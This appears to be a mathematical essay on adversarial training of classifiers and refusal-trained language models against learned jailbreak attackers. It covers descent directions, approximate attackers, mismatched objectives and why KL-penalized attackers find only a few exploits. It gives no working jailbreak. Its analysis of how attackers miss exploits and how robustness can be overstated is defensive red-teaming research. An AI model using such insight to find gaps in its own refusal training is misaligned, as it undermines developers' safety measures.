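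The failure requires a conflict between exploits as well as a tie. If $g_2$ were (0.5, 1), a step against $g_1$ would lower both losses. In general, the negative gradient at one maximizer is a descent direction if that gradient has a positive inner product with the gradients at all the others. Two jailbreaks that both call for a refusal may well meet this condition, since a defender that learns to refuse one will often become more likely to refuse the other.

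### Danskin's Descent Direction

The last row of the table is the direction that Latorre and colleagues propose, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). A convex combination of gradients is a weighted average with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. DDi finds the shortest one and steps against it:

$$p = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\|^2$$

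In the example the weights are 7/13 and 6/13, which gives $p$ = (4/13, 6/13), or about (0.31, 0.46).

The shortest combination $p$ works because every $g_i$ satisfies $g_i \cdot p \ge \|p\|^2$. If one didn't, shifting a little weight towards it would give a combination shorter than $p$. A step against $p$ therefore lowers the loss on every tied input at a rate of at least $\|p\|^2$. No other direction of the same length guarantees a faster decrease on all of them. For any direction $d$ of length 1, the largest of the products $d \cdot g_i$ is at least their weighted average $d \cdot p$, which is at least $-\|p\|$. If $p$ is zero, no direction lowers all the losses at a positive rate. This happens to the two-exploit defender at θ = 0.5, where equal weights on −4 and 4 give zero.

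A real attack set may contain infinitely many maximizers, so DDi uses a finite sample. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for a batch of training examples. DDi runs the search from $M$ different starting points to get $M$ attacks on each example. It then computes one gradient for the whole batch from the first attack on each example, another from the second attacks, and so on. Finally, it finds the shortest combination of the $M$ gradients, rescales it to length 1 and takes the step.

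Using only $M$ gradients for a batch weakens the guarantee. If each of two examples has ten tied attacks, there are 100 ways to pair them, and a direction that lowers the loss for ten of the pairs may raise it for others. The method also needs $M$ searches per example and $M$ backward passes per batch, and storing ten gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at two bytes per number.

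#### Results on pictures and text

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi increased robustness faster than standard adversarial training in the early stages, and was more stable. This was for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, a technique that rescales each layer's activations using averages over the batch. Standard training still performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, which are common in image recognition. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this. Cevher goes further in the lecture and says the lack of a descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

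Language models usually normalize each token's activations separately, and many use smooth activations, so they resemble the networks on which DDi did well. But when Raina and colleagues, again including Cevher, tried DDi on text classifiers, the results were discouraging. They trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used attacks on the model's token embeddings during training and attacks on the text itself during testing. The accuracies below are for an attack that misspells words.

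| Training | Average confidence on attacked reviews | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, gradients rescaled to length 1 | 99.9% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| Standard adversarial | 87.3% | 26.1% | – |
| Standard adversarial, gradients rescaled | 99.9% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| DDi, gradients rescaled | 99.9% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

DDi at first appeared to more than triple the accuracy of ordinary training. But the classifier's confidence was close to 100% for every answer, and small edits to the text barely changed it, so the attack couldn't identify promising edits. Raina and colleagues divided the classifier's raw scores by a constant, which brought its confidence back to a realistic level without changing any of its answers. When they ran the attack on this adjusted copy and tested the original classifier on the resulting texts,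 DDi's accuracy fell to 22.9%.

Raina and colleagues traced the false gain to rescaling the gradient, which had the same effect on ordinary training. With rescaling and calibration in both cases, DDi did 2.8 points worse than standard adversarial training under this attack. That difference is smaller than the 3.4-point spread reported for DDi, which suggests that combining several gradients made no measurable difference. Their experiments covered only text classifiers, so they don't show whether the early gains on CIFAR-10 were real.

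### Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are not

The counterexample requires two losses to be exactly equal, which will almost never happen. For a typical θ there is one maximizer, so $W$ has an ordinary gradient and the corollary holds. Even then, a descent direction only guarantees progress for sufficiently small steps, and when two losses are nearly equal, those steps may have to be very small.

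Take the same two gradients, but let the loss on input 2 start lower by δ. After a step of length $t$ against $g_1$, the loss on input 1 has fallen by $t$. The loss on input 2 has risen by $0.5t$, and it exceeds the original maximum when

$$0.5\,t > \delta, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad t > 2\delta$$

With a starting loss of 2.0 and δ = 0.01, the losses are:

| Step length | Input 1 | Input 2 | Worst case |
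|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.990 | 2.000 |
| 0.005 | 1.995 | 1.993 | 1.995 |
| 0.02 | 1.980 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.900 | 2.040 | 2.040 |

The corollary holds here, but a step of 0.1 still raises the worst-case loss. A step against $g_1$ can lower that loss by at most about 0.007, at a step length of 0.007. These figures assume the losses are linear, so they are only approximate for a real network, but the important comparison is between the step length and δ.

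Training also tends to produce ties, because reducing the largest loss stops lowering $W$ once another loss is just as large. If θ minimizes $W$ and has only one maximizer, the gradient there must be zero, so a minimum where the defender's gradient is non-zero must be a tie.

There is good evidence of near-ties in image classifiers. Repeated searches by Mądry and colleagues ended at very similar losses, but the altered pictures they produced were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* reports the same pattern. However, both studies compared only the altered pictures and their losses, not the gradients with respect to θ. A near-tie causes trouble only if those gradients conflict, and two different alterations of the same picture may well require similar changes to the classifier.

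### Why training on one attack can still work

Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on their adversarial examples fell steadily during training. This is encouraging, although that loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A plausible explanation for the decline is that later updates reverse increases in loss caused by earlier ones. If training on input 1 makes input 2 the worst case, an attacker that finds the current maximum will switch to input 2, and the next update will lower the loss on input 2.

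Suppose both losses start at 2.0 and each update moves θ by 0.1 times the gradient at the attacker's chosen input. The table compares an attacker that always picks the input with the higher current loss with one that keeps writing input 1.

| Update | Chosen by the first attacker | Worst-case loss, first attacker | Worst-case loss, always input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input 1 | 2.050 | 2.05 |
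| 2 | Input 2 | 1.950 | 2.10 |
| 3 | Input 1 | 1.975 | 2.15 |
| 4 | Input 2 | 1.900 | 2.20 |

Against the first attacker, some updates raise the defender's worst-case loss, but over many updates the loss falls at an average rate of 0.31 per unit of step size, the same as with the shortest combination of the gradients. Against the second attacker, every update raises the worst-case loss.

When the loss is convex in θ, this recovery has a theoretical basis. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient $g$ at any single maximizer is a subgradient of $W$. This means that for every other setting θ′,

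$$W(\theta') \;\ge\; W(\theta) + g \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$$

If θ′ has a lower worst-case loss than θ, the inner product is negative, so a short enough step against $g$ brings the defender closer to θ′, even if the step raises $W$. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so this argument supports the standard method but doesn't prove that it works.

Averaging over examples can help too. A batch of four might contain one example with the tied inputs 1 and 2, and three examples that each have a single maximizer with gradient (1, 1). If the attacker chooses input 1, the average gradient is (1, 0.75). A step against this average lowers the loss on input 2 at a rate of 0.25, because the other three examples outweigh the conflict.

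*AT-Field* (AAAI 2026) shows, however, that gradient descent can cycle when examples in different batches conflict. Long steps can cause similar problems. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study the extreme case, in which the attacker and the defender take turns and each responds fully to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier.

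A learned attacker that samples its outputs doesn't have to switch between inputs at the right moment, because training can average the gradient over its samples. In the two-gradient example, descending the average gradient lowers both losses if the attacker writes input 1 between 33% and 71% of the time and input 2 otherwise. If it writes input 1 90% of the time, the loss on input 2 rises at a rate of 0.33. An attacker that can write both exploits can therefore still make the defender worse against one of them by writing it too rarely.

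## When the attacker's output is only nearly the worst case

Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the worst-case loss at an exact maximizer, and a learned attacker's output usually falls short of one. For one example, let $\hat{x}$ be the attacker's output and $x^*$ an allowed input with the largest loss. The shortfall and the two gradients are

$$\delta = W(\theta) - L(\theta, \hat{x}) \qquad\quad \hat{g} = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \hat{x}) \qquad\quad g^* = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*)$$

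The defender steps against $\hat{g}$. A small δ means that the two losses are close, but the effect of the step depends on how the two gradients compare. Inferring that the gradients are also close requires a further assumption about the shape of the loss.

### Two favourable cases

Suppose first that the loss on every fixed input is convex in θ, as it is for a linear classifier with the usual logistic loss. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for any other setting θ′

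$$W(\theta') \;\ge\; L(\theta', \hat{x}) \;\ge\; L(\theta, \hat{x}) + \hat{g}\cdot(\theta' - \theta) \;=\; W(\theta) - \delta + \hat{g}\cdot(\theta' - \theta)$$

This makes $\hat{g}$ a δ-subgradient of $W$, which means it satisfies the subgradient inequality for exact maximizers to within δ. A short enough step in the direction $-\hat{g}$ therefore still moves the defender's parameters closer to any θ′ whose worst-case loss is more than δ below the current one.

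The shortfalls don't build up during training. Let $D$ be the defender's starting distance from the best setting, and let no gradient be longer than $G$. Applying the inequality to the best setting at each of $T$ steps of size η, and adding up the changes in squared distance, gives

$$\text{average } W(\theta_t) - \min W \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2} + \text{average } \delta_t$$

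More steps shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, which leaves only the average shortfall. For example, the two-exploit defender has losses of 4(1 − θ) and 4θ, both convex. Suppose its attacker always picks the stronger exploit unless the two losses differ by less than 0.4. The attacker can then be wrong only when θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, and outside that range training against its choice moves θ back. The worst-case loss settles at 2.2 or less, compared with a minimum of 2.0, apart from a small overshoot due to the step size.

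The other favourable case concerns the input. Suppose that the allowed set is convex and that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ along every straight line. There is then only one maximizer, and the loss falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola:

$$L(\theta, \hat{x}) \;\le\; L(\theta, x^*) - \frac{\mu}{2}\|\hat{x} - x^*\|^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\hat{x} - x^*\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\delta/\mu}$$

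If the θ-gradient also changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance in the input, then

$$\|\hat{g} - g^*\| \;\le\; \ell\,\sqrt{2\delta/\mu}$$

When there is a single maximizer, the worst-case loss $W$ has an ordinary gradient, $g^*$. A small enough step against $\hat{g}$ then lowers $W$ as long as the error, $\hat{g} - g^*$, is shorter than $g^*$. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) notes that $W$ may not have an ordinary gradient when the loss is concave but not strongly concave.

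The bound can be exact, for example with the loss $\theta x' - x'^2/2$ for $x'$ between −2 and 2, where μ and ℓ are both 1. At θ = 1 the best attack is $x' = 1$, and the true gradient is 1. An attacker that outputs 0.8 falls only 0.02 short of the maximum loss, but the resulting gradient is 0.8, an error of 0.2. Reducing the shortfall a hundredfold, to 0.0002, reduces the gradient error only tenfold.

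Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, prove that a whole training run converges under conditions like these. They measure an attack by how far the loss could still rise if it kept its current slope all the way to the best allowed input:

$$c(\hat{x}) = \max_{x' \in A(x)} (x' - \hat{x})\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta, \hat{x})$$

This first-order gap is zero when no allowed direction leads uphill. If it never exceeds $\delta_c$ during training, then

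$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla W(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2\ell^2\delta_c}{\mu}$$

where $W$ is now the average over examples, σ² bounds the variance of the batch gradients, Δ is the largest possible reduction in worst-case loss, and Λ is a smoothness constant. The first term disappears with enough steps, but the second doesn't. With ℓ = μ = 1 and $\delta_c$ = 0.02, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient shrinks to a typical length of about 0.2. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) proves a similar theorem for another training method, with an error term for an attacker that takes only finitely many steps.

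The first-order gap was also useful in experiments. When Wang and colleagues varied the step size of the search on CIFAR-10, the final losses on the attacked pictures were almost the same, but the runs with gaps closer to zero produced more robust classifiers. Using one-step attacks for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved the final robustness, so a large shortfall early in training seems to do little lasting harm. Wang and colleagues therefore gradually required smaller gaps during training. On a wide residual network, this raised accuracy under a 20-step search from 45.8% to 48.70%, but only from 46.8% to 47.27% under the strongest attack they tried, and clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.03%.

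### Why neither case covers prompts

A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters θ, and it isn't concave in the input, even when the input is an image. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the maxima their searches had found, and it dipped in the middle. A concave loss would have stayed at least as high as the lower of the two endpoints. Concavity has no direct meaning for prompts, because there is no straight line between two prompts. Distance isn't much help either, because two prompts that differ by one token can have very different effects on the defender.

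Without these conditions, two inputs with almost equal losses can have unrelated gradients. The earlier example had gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. If the losses are 2.00 on input 1 and 1.99 on input 2, an exact attacker writes input 1, and very short training steps on it lower the worst-case loss. An attacker that writes input 2 has a shortfall of only 0.01, but training on its output raises the loss on input 1 at a rate of 0.5, whatever the step size.

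A large shortfall in loss can also be harmless. A mild version of a jailbreak might have a loss of 1.0 and the full version a loss of 3.0, but if the correct response to both is the same refusal, their gradients may point in nearly the same direction.

#### A guarantee that does reach prompts

A weaker guarantee holds for prompts over many steps. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves it without assuming convexity or concavity. The main requirement is smoothness. If the θ-gradient of the loss on a fixed input changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance in θ, the convex inequality survives with one extra term:

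$$W(\theta') \;\ge\; W(\theta) - \delta + \hat{g}\cdot(\theta' - \theta) - \frac{M}{2}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2$$

The theorem also assumes smoothness in the input, but the argument uses only smoothness in θ, so it works for discrete tokens. The two-gradient example shows why such a guarantee is plausible. An attacker whose shortfall never exceeds 0.01 can keep writing input 2 only until the loss on input 1 is higher by 0.01. It must then switch to input 1, and the next updates bring that loss back down.

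To measure progress, the theorem uses a smoothed version of $W$ called the Moreau envelope:

$$W_\lambda(\theta) = \min_{\theta'}\Big[W(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2\Big]$$

The slope of $W$ itself may not show whether θ is nearly optimal. If $W(\theta) = |\theta|$, the slope has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so it is as large at θ = 0.05 as it is far from the minimum. With λ = 0.5, the envelope's slope at θ = 0.05 is only 0.1. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) still treats the envelope's slope as the standard measure for such problems.

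With λ = 1/(2M) and suitably small steps, the average squared slope of the envelope falls to at most 4Mδ. A typical θ from a long run is therefore within about $\sqrt{\delta/M}$ of a setting where no direction lowers the worst-case loss faster than about $2\sqrt{M\delta}$. For M = 1 and δ = 0.01, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.2. If M stays at 1 and δ rises to 1, they are 1 and 2, which may be too loose to be useful.

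Nobody knows $M$ for a large language model, and the worst-case loss can be nearly flat at a setting and still be high. The theorem still gives some support to training against an attacker that is always close to the true maximum, but little if the attacker never writes certain exploits, because those exploits count toward δ.

### Gradients that reverse or vanish

Jiang and colleagues warn that an approximate attack often gives a "highly unreliable or even completely wrong search direction", with

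$$\hat{g}\cdot g^* < 0$$

When there is only one maximizer, the sign of the inner product between the loss gradient at the attacker's output and the gradient at the exact worst case determines whether a very small training step on that example raises or lowers its worst-case loss. Jiang and colleagues argue correctly that the attacker is very unlikely to find the exact solution. But this doesn't imply that the two gradients often oppose each other, and they didn't measure the inner product.

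Their example $f(u, v) = uv$ shows that a nearly worst-case attack can reverse the defender's gradient, which is the attacker's value $v$. If $v$ is limited to between −1 and 1 and $u$ = 0.01, the best attack is $v$ = 1, which gives a gradient of 1. An attacker still at $v$ = −1, its best choice when $u$ was negative, falls short of the best attack by only 0.02 but gives a gradient of −1. As the two players circle the solution, the gradient has the wrong sign for half of each cycle.

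A poor attack can also stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with one parameter:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1 \le x' \le 1}\ \max(\theta x', 0)^2$$

At θ = 1 the worst input is $x' = 1$, with a loss of 1 and a gradient of 2, so a step against the gradient would lower θ towards the solution at 0. But the loss is also flat at $x' = 0$, and an attacker may stop there. If it does, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so θ stays at 1.

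Wang and colleagues' first-order gap is also zero at $x' = 0$, so it can't detect this failure. The loss has zero slope for both players there, although the worst-case loss is 1 and could easily fall. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) makes the general point that, when the loss isn't concave in the input, a point that satisfies both players' first-order conditions for equilibrium may be unrelated to the stationary points of the worst-case loss.

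Something similar can happen with prompts. If the defender's loss is the negative log-probability of a refusal, its gradient is close to zero on any prompt the defender is already nearly certain to refuse. If the attacker writes only such prompts, the defender learns almost nothing, but the low loss makes the training look successful.

### The set the attacker can reach

For searches that stop short of the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues fall back on a smaller set $S$ of inputs, over which the input found is the maximum. The gradient there is then a descent direction for

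$$W_S(\theta) = \max_{x' \in S} L(\theta, x')$$

This argument depends on several premises, and a learned attacker satisfies them to different degrees.

A suitable set $S$ always exists, because the set containing only the attacker's output qualifies. But with that choice, the theorem shows only that a small step against a non-zero gradient lowers the loss on that input, which is true of any non-zero gradient. The argument becomes more useful as $S$ grows. For an image, $S$ might be a region around the local maximum. For a learned attacker, the natural choice is every input it generates with more than negligible probability.

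The attacker's output must also maximize the loss over $S$, and a single sample often doesn't. In the earlier invented breakdown of the attacker's shortfall, the trained attacker reached an average loss of 2.1 with one try and 3.4 with 1,000. A typical single sample would be the maximum only if $S$ excluded many stronger prompts that the same attacker can write. Training on the best of several samples comes closer to meeting this requirement. If several inputs in $S$ tie for the maximum, their gradients must not conflict, as the counterexample to the corollary shows.

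Finally, $S$ has to stay fixed. It can stay fixed during one update, but refitting the attacker changes its range, so successive updates may lower different functions. The two-exploit defender fails this way when it takes ten steps between refits. The argument holds within every phase, but the worst-case loss never improves.

Mądry and colleagues conclude that the step lowers the loss on the attack found, "thus making progress towards a robust model". A small enough step does lower that loss, but it makes progress towards a robust model only if it doesn't make other inputs more damaging.

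A defender with a low $W_S$ resists an attacker confined to $S$, which is useful if real attackers face the same limits, for example because a filter blocks unreadable prompts. But a low $W_S$ does not guarantee resistance to attacks outside $S$. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game*, Cevher and co-authors trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on one-step attacks and compared its best saved version, chosen on separate validation data, with the final one. From the best version to the final one, accuracy under the one-step attack hardly changed, from 94.26% to 94.22%, but accuracy under a ten-step search fell from 42.64% to 1.49%, so testing with the training attack alone would not have revealed that the classifier had lost nearly all its protection against stronger attacks.

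Combining attackers makes $S$ larger. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* describes training on the strongest result from several searches, each with a different limit on how the picture may change. If every search were exact, the strongest result would be the true maximum over the union of their sets. In practice, a single search that chose among step types at each iteration did better, reaching 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against all three attack types, compared with 40.6% for simpler combinations. This suggests that much of each attacker's shortfall remains when separate attackers are combined.

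### When the attacker responds to the defender

The restricted-set argument holds the attacker fixed during an update, but refitting makes its parameters depend on the defender's. If φ(θ) is the attacker that fitting would produce for defender θ, its average loss $V$ changes in two ways:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}V(\theta, \phi(\theta)) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial V}{\partial \phi}$$

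The defender's update normally uses only the first term. By the envelope theorem, the second term vanishes if φ is stationary for the same loss ($\partial V/\partial\phi = 0$). Small changes in φ then have no first-order effect on the loss, so the attacker's response to the defender's update doesn't affect the gradient. If φ maximizes $V$ and no other maximizer ties with it, the first term is the gradient of the worst case over all attackers of that architecture. Stationarity alone doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker may have stopped at a poor solution.

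An attacker that is still improving isn't stationary, so the second term remains. Including it in the update may not help, because the full derivative rewards the defender for making the attacker fall further short of the worst case, even if every exploit still works. Leaving the term out avoids this direct incentive, but the first term alone isn't the gradient of the worst-case loss either.

A penalty for diverging from the reference model also makes $\partial V/\partial\phi$ non-zero, but the consequences are less serious. Suppose the attacker's loss is θφ and the penalty is φ²/2. The attacker's best choice is φ = θ, which gives a loss of θ². The slope of this loss is 2θ, but the defender's update uses a slope of θ, which is the slope of the penalized value, θ²/2. In general, a penalty that doesn't contain θ doesn't change the defender's gradient. With a fully fitted attacker, the defender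 therefore minimizes a penalized worst case, which is lower than the true one.

Some attackers respond to θ without any refitting. Jiang and colleagues' gradient attacker receives the classifier's current gradient, and an attacker that reads the defender's replies changes its prompts when the replies change. Their outputs depend on θ even when φ is fixed, which adds another missing term:

$$\Big(\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x L(\theta, \hat{x})$$

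For images, this is zero if the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero at $\hat{x}$, but it can be nonzero even when φ is a stationary point of the average loss.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) bounds a similar term for a different threat, an attacker who fine-tunes the defender's own weights. The attack starts at θ and takes $T$ gradient steps, so its end point moves whenever θ does. Ignoring that movement changes the defender's gradient by at most a fraction

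$$(1 - \eta M)^{-T} - 1$$

of the full gradient's length, where η is the attack's step size and $M$ is the smoothness constant of the attacker's loss. If ηM = 0.001, the error is at most 10.5% after 100 steps. After about 690 steps the bound passes 100% and no longer guarantees that the two gradients even roughly agree. The bound works because a short attack with small steps changes smoothly with its starting point. A prompt attack can instead switch to a different token after a tiny change in θ.

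### When the attacker's reward is not the defender's loss

Danskin's theorem and the envelope theorem both require the attacker to maximize the same function that the defender minimizes. Paulus and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite do this. Their attacker raises the probability that the defender begins a compliant answer, while the defender trains to raise the probability of a refusal. The two goals usually agree, but an evasive answer is neither compliance nor refusal. Here is an invented example:

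| | Probability of compliance | Probability of refusal | Attacker's reward (log-probability of compliance) | Defender's loss (minus log-probability of refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.61 | 2.30 |

An attacker that perfectly maximizes its reward writes prompt 1. The defender's loss on that prompt is 1.79 below the worst case, and further training on the same reward won't reduce the gap. A defender trained on prompt 1 therefore isn't minimizing its own worst-case loss, though prompt 1 may well be the right one to train on, since it is more likely to draw out harmful help.

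Cevher and co-authors show that image classifiers have a deeper version of this problem. Developers want to minimize the number of misclassifications, but that number changes in jumps, so the defender and the attacker usually both optimize cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class. Minimizing cross-entropy is reasonable for the defender because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error. But when the attacker maximizes this upper bound, that doesn't guarantee any error occurs.

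With ten classes, for example, one attack might spread the probabilities almost evenly, with 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on one wrong class and 0.10 on each of the others. The classifier is still right, although the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another attack causes an error by giving 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong one, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy therefore chooses the first input, which the classifier still gets right.

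Cevher and co-authors also construct a three-class linear classifier where this happens. Its scores for the input $(x_1, x_2)$ are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, the starting input is (0, −1), and class 1 is correct. The attacker can move the input by a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker maximizes | Move | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Class 1, correct |
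| Margin of a wrong class | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3, wrong |

They therefore propose a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and defender have different objectives. The attacker maximizes the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. This margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. The defender then minimizes cross-entropy on the input the attacker finds. AdvGame also gives its language-model attacker and defender separate objectives.

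On CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps each, the new method and standard training reached almost the same peak accuracy under an independent adaptive attack (44.32% and 44.36%). By the end of training, standard training had dropped to 42.62%, while the new method was at 44.12%. The new method's drawback is that it runs a separate search for each wrong class.

The case against cross-entropy is somewhat overstated. If its true maximum is below about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half on every allowed input, so no attack can succeed. Training that brought the maximum this low would therefore guarantee robustness, but classifiers that still fail on more than half of attacked pictures are far from this threshold.

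The proposed game has a theoretical weakness because an input that maximizes the margin generally doesn't maximize cross-entropy. The envelope theorem therefore doesn't remove the term for how the attack changes with θ. The defender's step is ordinary training on well-chosen mistakes, and Danskin's theorem doesn't guarantee that it is a descent step for a worst-case loss. The same applies when a judge rewards a language-model attacker while the defender minimizes a different loss.

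### How to test it

A developer can measure whether training on a particular attacker's output lowers the worst-case loss. The frozen-defender comparison proposed for the amortization gap would work if it compared the defender's gradients, rather than its losses, at the attacker's prompts and at the searched prompts, for single requests and for whole batches. Two independent searches would provide a baseline. If their gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.3, an attacker whose gradients also have a similarity of 0.3 to a search's is doing as well as another search.

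Storing full gradients takes a lot of memory, but there is a cheaper way to find out whether they agree. If an update changes the parameters by a small amount $u$, then for a searched prompt $x_s$

$$L(\theta + u, x_s) - L(\theta, x_s) \;\approx\; u\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_s)$$

Scoring the searched prompts before and after the update therefore gives the sign of the inner product using only forward passes. It also tests the actual update, which matters because common optimizers rescale the gradient before applying it.

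These prompts stay fixed, so the comparison can't reveal whether other prompts have become worse. That requires a second search after the update. With invented losses, the results over a stretch of training might look like this:

| Prompts | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the attacker before training | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Found by the first search | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Found by a search of the current defender | 3.4 | 3.5 |

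The attacker's gradients were useful here because they also lowered the loss on the searched prompts. But other prompts ended up with higher losses, and the best available estimate of the worst-case loss rose. If the value in the second row had also risen, the attacker's gradients would have been the cause. Both searches need the same budget, because a weaker second search could make the defender look safer than it is.

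The second search is too noisy to measure the effect of a single update. If search results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 per request, a comparison over 400 requests has a standard error of about 0.035, which is probably much larger than that effect. Comparing checkpoints hundreds of updates apart would be more informative.

Two further checks would help to explain a bad result. The first is to train a copy of the attacker for longer on the defender's own loss, with the defender frozen. If that loss rises quickly, the attacker was not close to stationary and the envelope theorem doesn't apply. The second is to rank a sample of the attacker's prompts by the attacker's reward and by the defender's loss, to see how far the two objectives differ. If the rankings disagree, more training on the same reward may not bring the attacker's prompts any closer to the defender's worst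 case.

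## Why trained attackers find only a few exploits

Training the attacker on exactly the defender's loss would remove the mismatch between their objectives, but it still wouldn't lead the attacker to write more than one kind of prompt. Suppose three exploits work on a defender and earn rewards of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9. An attacker that writes them with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ has an expected reward of

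$$p_1 + 0.95\,p_2 + 0.9\,p_3$$

An even split averages 0.95, while always writing exploit 1 gives 1.0. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the best attacker puts all its probability on the best prompt. If several prompts tie for best, any split between them is equally good, including writing only one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that better exploration wouldn't change this. An attacker that had tried every prompt would still settle on the same one.

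This behaviour is called mode-seeking. The attacker concentrates on one or a few high-reward outputs and rarely produces others that are nearly as good. This lowers its coverage, the share of distinct exploits that it produces often enough for them to appear in training. With 1,000 samples per round, an exploit that makes up 1% of the attacker's output will almost certainly appear in a given round, while one that makes up a millionth of it almost certainly won't.

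### What the KL penalty changes

Most attackers also train with a KL penalty. For an attacker that writes prompts with probabilities $p$, let the penalized objective $J(p)$ be the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The notation below omits the request $x$.

To find the best attacker, multiply each prompt's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

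$$p^*(x') = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\,\exp(r(x')/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x')/\beta)\big]$$

Solving this for $r(x')$ and substituting it into $J$ cancels the reference probabilities. What remains is an identity that *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states in this form:

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

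Only the KL term depends on the attacker, and it is zero only when $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the unique optimum, where the objective equals $\beta \log Z$.

The table gives the optimal attacker's output for the three exploits, assuming for now that no other prompts exist.

| Reference probabilities | β | Exploit 1 (reward 1.0) | Exploit 2 (0.95) | Exploit 3 (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
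| Equal | 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| In ratio 1 : 0.01 : 0.0001 | 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

In the last row, exploit 3 has about a 4% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so a defender that trains on a few thousand samples will probably never see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse because the optimum gives every output some probability. The optimum does, but that probability can be too small for an exploit to appear in training.

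GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain such cases with the ratio between any two outputs $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output about 10^43 times as likely as the other. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. An exploit that the reference model rarely writes therefore stays rare relative to a common one with the same reward.

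When a rare exploit has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which the attacker mostly writes. Suppose the rare exploit has a reward of 1.0, the common one has 0.9, and the reference model writes the common one 10,000 times as often. The attacker is equally likely to write either at β = 0.1/log(10,000), or about 0.011. At β = 0.02 the common exploit is 67 times as likely, and at β = 0.005 the rare one is nearly 50,000 times as likely. Neither is more than ten times as likely as the other only when β is between about 0.009 and 0.014. A single β is unlikely to keep every pair of exploits this balanced.

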